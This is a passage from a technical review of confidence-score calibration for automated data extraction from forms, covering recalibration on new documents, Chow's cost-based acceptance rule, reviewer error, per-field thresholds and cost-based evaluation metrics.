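Harikrishnan and colleagues took the network trained on familiar documents and continued training it on labelled fields from the new forms. About 120 of these fields were enough to recover much of the ranking for locations. The table shows AUROC on other documents from the same collection.

| Score | Collection | No new labels | About 120 labelled fields | Most labels tested |
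|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Form-NLU | 0.641 | 0.905 | 0.971 (4,376 fields) |
| Location | VRDU | 0.675 | 0.829 | 0.871 (358 fields) |
| Value | Form-NLU | 0.605 | 0.799 | 0.960 (4,376 fields) |
| Value | VRDU | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.769 (358 fields) |

Under the normal model, the gains for locations would raise coverage at a 10% error target from almost nothing to 49% on Form-NLU and from about 7% to 50% on VRDU. A new network trained on the same labels had lower AUROCs (0.841 and 0.771), so the original training was still useful.

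On VRDU, however, the new labels made the value score worse at every number of labels tested. The paper's abstract mentions only the gains for locations. Gemini made few mistakes on these forms, so 124 labelled fields would contain only about 17 wrong values to learn from. The test documents contained at most 143 fields, about 19 of them wrong, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A company in this position might do better to keep the original value score and use the labels to choose a new threshold.

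120 fields may also be too few for more varied documents. The 117 fields from Form-NLU came from ten copies of the same form, and the 124 from VRDU came from 50 documents in at most three templates. A bank with invoices from hundreds of suppliers would probably need many more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that the number of labels needed to adapt a model varies widely. Fine-tuned Laya became more accurate than Jev with 250 labelled items on financial tweets, but needed 4,000 on voice-assistant requests.

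*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) proposes an approach for new, unlabelled documents. It trains the confidence score on familiar data mixed with examples from another known domain, to try to make the score more reliable on domains that were not in the training data.

Correcting only the scale of the scores needs fewer changes but achieves less. Harikrishnan and colleagues fitted a temperature on 100 labelled fields, which lowered ECE by 0.004 to 0.159 in all eight tests on unfamiliar forms. However, temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.50 to the other. With fine-tuned Qwen, about half of the VRDU values scored below 0.50, yet about 78% of those were correct, so no temperature could reduce ECE below about 0.14. Platt scaling could also shift the scores upwards.

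The paper states that temperature scaling leaves coverage at a fixed threshold unchanged, but this is true only at a threshold of 0.50. At 0.80, a temperature above 1 lowers coverage and one below 1 raises it, unless the threshold is rescaled along with the scores. Harikrishnan and colleagues rightly add that a company could skip temperature scaling and use the 100 labels to choose a new threshold, although a sample that small can support only a weak statistical guarantee.

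A company also has to notice when its documents have changed. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for unfamiliar text before applying any confidence threshold and sending severe cases straight to review, but they did not build or test such a check. The confidence scores may not reveal the change. On both news and tweets, names that appeared in all or nearly all of the samples were correct less often than those that appeared in somewhat fewer, because the model kept extracting the same prominent capitalized words.

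## When calibration matters for acceptance

Calibration matters when a company sets its acceptance threshold from costs alone, pools types of field whose scores need different corrections, or uses the scores as probabilities. It does not affect which extractions a filter accepts if one increasing mapping would calibrate all the scores, the company sets the threshold using a labelled sample, and the mix of documents stays the same.

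### Costs and Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs $1 and an error that reaches the database costs $20. Accepting an extraction that has probability p of being correct costs 20(1 − p) dollars on average. Reviewing it costs $1 if the reviewer always finds the right value. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

$$p>1-\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

With these costs, the cutoff under Chow's rule is 0.95 (Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970).

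An extraction with a score of 0.97 passes, with an apparent expected loss of $0.60. If extractions with that score are correct only 85% of the time, the expected loss is $3, so accepting each one costs $2 more than reviewing it. Underconfidence also wastes money. If an extraction scores 0.90 but has a 98% chance of being correct, the company pays $1 for a review to avoid an expected loss of $0.40.

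*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that a wrong probability costs money only when it changes the action. A score of 0.99 that should be 0.96 does no harm here because the action is the same, although the error raises ECE.

Chow's rule is stricter than a 5% error target because it limits the chance of error for each accepted extraction, while the target limits only the average. In the earlier model of normally distributed scores, with 80% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.90 and perfect calibration, a 5% target accepts 68 of every 100 extractions. Reviews and errors then cost about $100 in total, the same as reviewing everything. Chow's rule accepts only 42, of which 1.8% are wrong, and the total cost is about $73. The other 26 extractions accepted under the target are wrong about 10% of the time, so each costs about $2 in errors instead of $1 for a review.

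A company with enough labelled extractions could also test every threshold on them and choose the cheapest, and calibration would again make no difference. The audit *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compared this approach with Chow's formula on Portuguese requests to a voice assistant. When an error cost as much as ten reviews, Chow's cutoff of 0.90 gave Jev an average cost of 0.248 reviews per request, compared with 0.234 for a threshold fitted to labelled data. Jev's scores were well calibrated, so the formula alone worked almost as well.

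For the multilingual version of Laya, the same cutoff gave a loss equivalent to 0.99 reviews per request, about the same as having a person check everything. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.79. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, the loss was 3.04 before temperature scaling and 1.28 after it, so using even the corrected scores was worse than having a person check everything.

A fitted threshold can also do worse than Chow's formula. For a fine-tuned version of Laya, with one error weighted as heavily as 100 reviews, the average loss per request was equivalent to 0.90 reviews with the fitted threshold and 0.59 with Chow's cutoff. A threshold this strict is fitted to only a few errors in the labelled sample.

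Calibrated probabilities are most useful when the cost of an error varies. If a wrong order number costs $5 to fix and a wrong bank account number costs $500, the cutoffs are 0.80 and 0.998. If the cost depends on the invoice amount, every invoice has its own cutoff, and no labelled sample could be large enough to fit them all separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) also concludes that one threshold is generally not optimal for fields with different error costs.

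Differences in the cost of errors also affect which extractions to review when reviewers have limited time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that it is best to review the cases with the largest expected saving, which is the probability of an error times its cost, minus the cost of the review. If a review costs $1, checking a bank account number with a 4% chance of being wrong saves an expected $19 when an error would cost $500. An order number with a 15% chance of being wrong is not worth reviewing when an error would cost $5, but a queue sorted from lowest to highest confidence would put it first.

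### Finding errors and correcting them

Reviewers make mistakes too. Lonkar lets r be the probability that a field is still wrong after review. Reviewing is then cheaper than accepting when

$$p<1-r-\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If 2% of reviewed fields remain wrong, the cutoff in the $1 and $20 example falls from 0.95 to 0.93. If that share is high enough, no review is worth paying for.

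In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be when the reviewer is another model. Their classifier labelled the sentiment of news articles towards named people and organisations. On SentiCoref, a collection of Slovenian news, 20% of its labels were wrong. Among the tenth of labels with the lowest confidence, 42% were wrong (90 of 216), so the confidence score was useful for finding errors.

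The next table shows what happened when other models reconsidered those 216 labels.

| Action | Errors corrected | Correct labels made wrong | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a second classifier's label | 24 | 59 | 125 |
| Average the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | 112 |
| Ask Gemma 3 27B, with the name hidden | 8 | 17 | 99 |
| Ask Gemma 3 27B, with the name shown | 11 | 9 | 88 |

Correcting all 90 errors would have raised the average F1 over the three sentiment classes by 9.14 points. The best action in the table removed two errors overall and raised the average by 0.90 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. If an error cost $20, calls to Gemma would have been worthwhile only at less than 19 cents each.

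The result depends on the data as well as the model. On a collection of English political news, averaging the two classifiers raised F1 by 1.51 points. A person who can see the original page may also correct extracted data much more reliably than these models corrected sentiment labels. A company can check this by recording how often its reviewers miss an error or change a correct value, as Lonkar recommends.

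### Recalibrating each type of field

A pool of extractions can contain field types whose scores need correcting in opposite directions. Suppose a model extracts 100 delivery addresses, all with a score of 0.99, and 80 are correct. It also extracts 100 currencies, all with a score of 0.90, and 98 are correct. A threshold of 0.99 accepts only the addresses, with a 20% error rate. Lowering it to 0.90 accepts everything, with an 11% error rate, so no single threshold meets a 5% error target.

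Recalibrating the pool as a whole does not help. Isotonic regression would give every field a score of 0.89, which makes ECE zero but leaves no way to rank the fields. Recalibrating each type separately gives currency fields a score of 0.98 and address fields 0.80. The currency fields now rank first, AUROC rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and the company can accept half the fields with a 2% error rate.

The order within each type has not changed, so the earlier result about increasing mappings still holds, and separate thresholds on the original scores would accept the same fields. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes separate thresholds for image classification, after showing that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

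Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured the same problem for Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions, mostly about support tickets and sentiment. On questions with twelve options, Laya's average confidence was 0.947, but only 72.2% of its answers were correct. On questions with three to five options, its average confidence was 0.633, and 68.7% were correct. These errors partly cancelled when the groups were pooled, so the pooled ECE was 0.073, while the average ECE of the separate groups was 0.143.

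Using a single temperature for all questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. Confidence had to be much lower on the twelve-option questions but higher on those with fewer options, so no shared correction could suit both. The table shows the results at a 10% error target.

| Method | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, each group recalibrated | 46.3% | 10.5% |
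| One threshold per group, original scores | 45.4% | 10.3% |

The two methods that treat the groups separately perform almost equally well. On average, all three methods exceeded the target error rate because Khan and Misri chose thresholds without a margin for sampling error. After recalibration, the accepted answers to twelve-option questions were still wrong 15% of the time. A single threshold controls only the average error rate, which is also why errors in one section of the drug labels went unnoticed.

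Recalibration has an advantage when groups are small because it needs far fewer labels than setting a separate threshold for each group. Ten labelled answers per group were enough to lower the average group ECE to 0.089. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the voice-assistant requests fell into 59 categories with about 17 labelled examples each. At a 1% error target, separate thresholds without a safety margin exceeded the target in 34% to 85% of random splits, and with a margin they accepted nothing. A company with many small categories could recalibrate each one and then set a single threshold on the whole labelled sample.

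The audit also shows that a global correction can leave individual groups badly calibrated. After temperature scaling, the multilingual Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on the Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. The median over groups was 0.142. Some of this is noise, because small samples inflate ECE. Khan and Misri's simulations show that a perfectly calibrated group of 89 answers can reach about 0.14 by chance, and one of 25 answers about 0.20. The median could therefore be mostly noise, but the figure for dates and times is probably too high to be.

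The effect is sometimes small. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), a single temperature left general decisions overconfident by 1.4 percentage points and made medical and financial ones underconfident by 1.1 and 2.0 points. Such differences would matter for a 1% error target but hardly for a 10% one.

Which groups to separate is not always obvious. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits a temperature for each question type and notes that this cannot help when a model is overconfident on one source of data and underconfident on another source of the same type. Khan and Misri found such differences among questions with three to five options, where Laya was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 points in Arabic. For extracted data, field type is a sensible place to start. Kumar reports that calibration varies between field types on invoices, but leaves separate thresholds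 for future work.

### Using the score as a probability

A company with no labels for a new batch can set a threshold if its scores are calibrated. It accepts extractions from the highest score down, as long as the average score of those accepted stays at or above 0.95. The expected error rate among them is then at most 5%.

ECE gives a limit on how far this can go wrong. If the threshold falls on the edge of a bin, then

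$$\bigl|\text{average accepted score}-\text{accepted accuracy}\bigr|\le\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{\text{coverage}}$$

Even a small ECE can be too large for a strict error target. With an ECE of 0.02 and 40% coverage, the actual error rate among accepted items could exceed the predicted rate by as much as five percentage points, so a threshold meant to allow 5% errors could allow 10%.

The audit's test of Jev in other languages shows where this method could help. A threshold chosen on English requests for a 5% error target failed in 43 of the 51 other languages and regional versions, although Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.030. The English threshold accepted more than 99% of requests. In other languages, Jev's accuracy was up to 9.4 points lower, so accepting nearly everything meant accepting too many errors. Jev's scores fell along with its accuracy, but the threshold stayed the same. Raising the threshold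 until the average accepted score reached 0.95 would have brought the error rate closer to the target. But a company would need some labels in each language to know that the scores were still calibrated there.

With calibrated scores, a company can also apply the correction for a new base error rate described for VERDICT, but it cannot tell from unlabelled data whether that correction is appropriate. Suppose half of its past extractions scored 0.95 and half scored 0.60, and both scores were calibrated. In a new batch, 30% score 0.95. If the scores are still calibrated, accuracy has fallen from 77.5% to 70.5%, and 5% of the high-scoring extractions are wrong. But the new batch could instead contain more errors of the same kinds as before, with correct and incorrect extractions each receiving high and low scores in the same proportions as in the past. Accuracy would then be 38%, and 23% of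 the high-scoring extractions would be wrong.

Both explanations fit the new scores equally well. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one explanation will be wrong under the other. A small labelled sample from the new batch would usually reveal a difference this large.

The same limits apply to estimating how many errors a batch contains. If 1,000 accepted extractions have an average score of 0.97, about 30 should be wrong. In the example with addresses and currencies, the original scores predict 11 errors, but there are 22. The estimates by type are worse. The scores predict one error among the addresses, where there are 20, and ten among the currencies, where there are two. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) handles a similar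 problem in medical images, where confidence is biased for rare classes, by fitting a separate correction for each class.

Finally, the score has to be calibrated when a person may read it next to a single value. Someone who sees "0.97" beside a drug dose will reasonably take it as a 97% chance that the dose is correct.

Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should instead match its own uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer again. This is useful when answers vary between attempts, but a model that repeats the same mistake would meet this standard while expressing confidence in a wrong value, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A reader of extracted data needs the probability that the value is correct.

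### Evaluating scores by the cost of decisions

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, argue that evaluation should measure the cost of the decisions people make with the scores. They call it a major flaw that AURC ignores calibration. Their metric sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a review at γ, and assumes that the user follows Chow's rule, accepting an answer with score s when 1 − s is at most γ. It then takes a weighted average of the cost over all values of γ from 0 to 1, with the weights controlled by a setting called n. They recommend n = 0 when errors are very costly, because it gives the most weight to low values of γ.

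The choice of metric can change which score looks best. On 455 trivia questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, verbalized confidence and the probability of the generated text had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025), but their costs with n = 0 were 0.462 and 0.272. The two scores would work about equally well with fitted thresholds, but verbalized confidence would result in much higher costs for someone who took the scores literally.

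With n = 1, every value of γ has equal weight, and the metric takes a familiar form for generated answers. An answer with score s contributes

$$\int_0^{1-s}2\gamma\,d\gamma+2s\,e=(1-s)^2+2s\,e$$

where e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. This equals (1 − s)² for a correct answer and 1 + s² for a wrong one, so the average is the Brier score plus the error rate. The published results agree with this to within rounding.

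On a fixed set of extractions, this version of the metric therefore ranks confidence scores exactly as the Brier score does. For the ten invoice extractions, it also rates a constant score of 0.80 above the perfect filter's scores of 0.51 and 0.50. That is reasonable if users apply Chow's rule to the raw scores. If a review costs 30% as much as an error, users relying on the perfect filter's scores would review all ten extractions, although eight are safe to accept.

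Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metric may not suit users who choose thresholds empirically and don't need interpretable scores. A company that knows its costs also doesn't need to average over γ. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $20, γ is 0.05, and the company can compare confidence scores by their total cost at that value, using the thresholds it would set.
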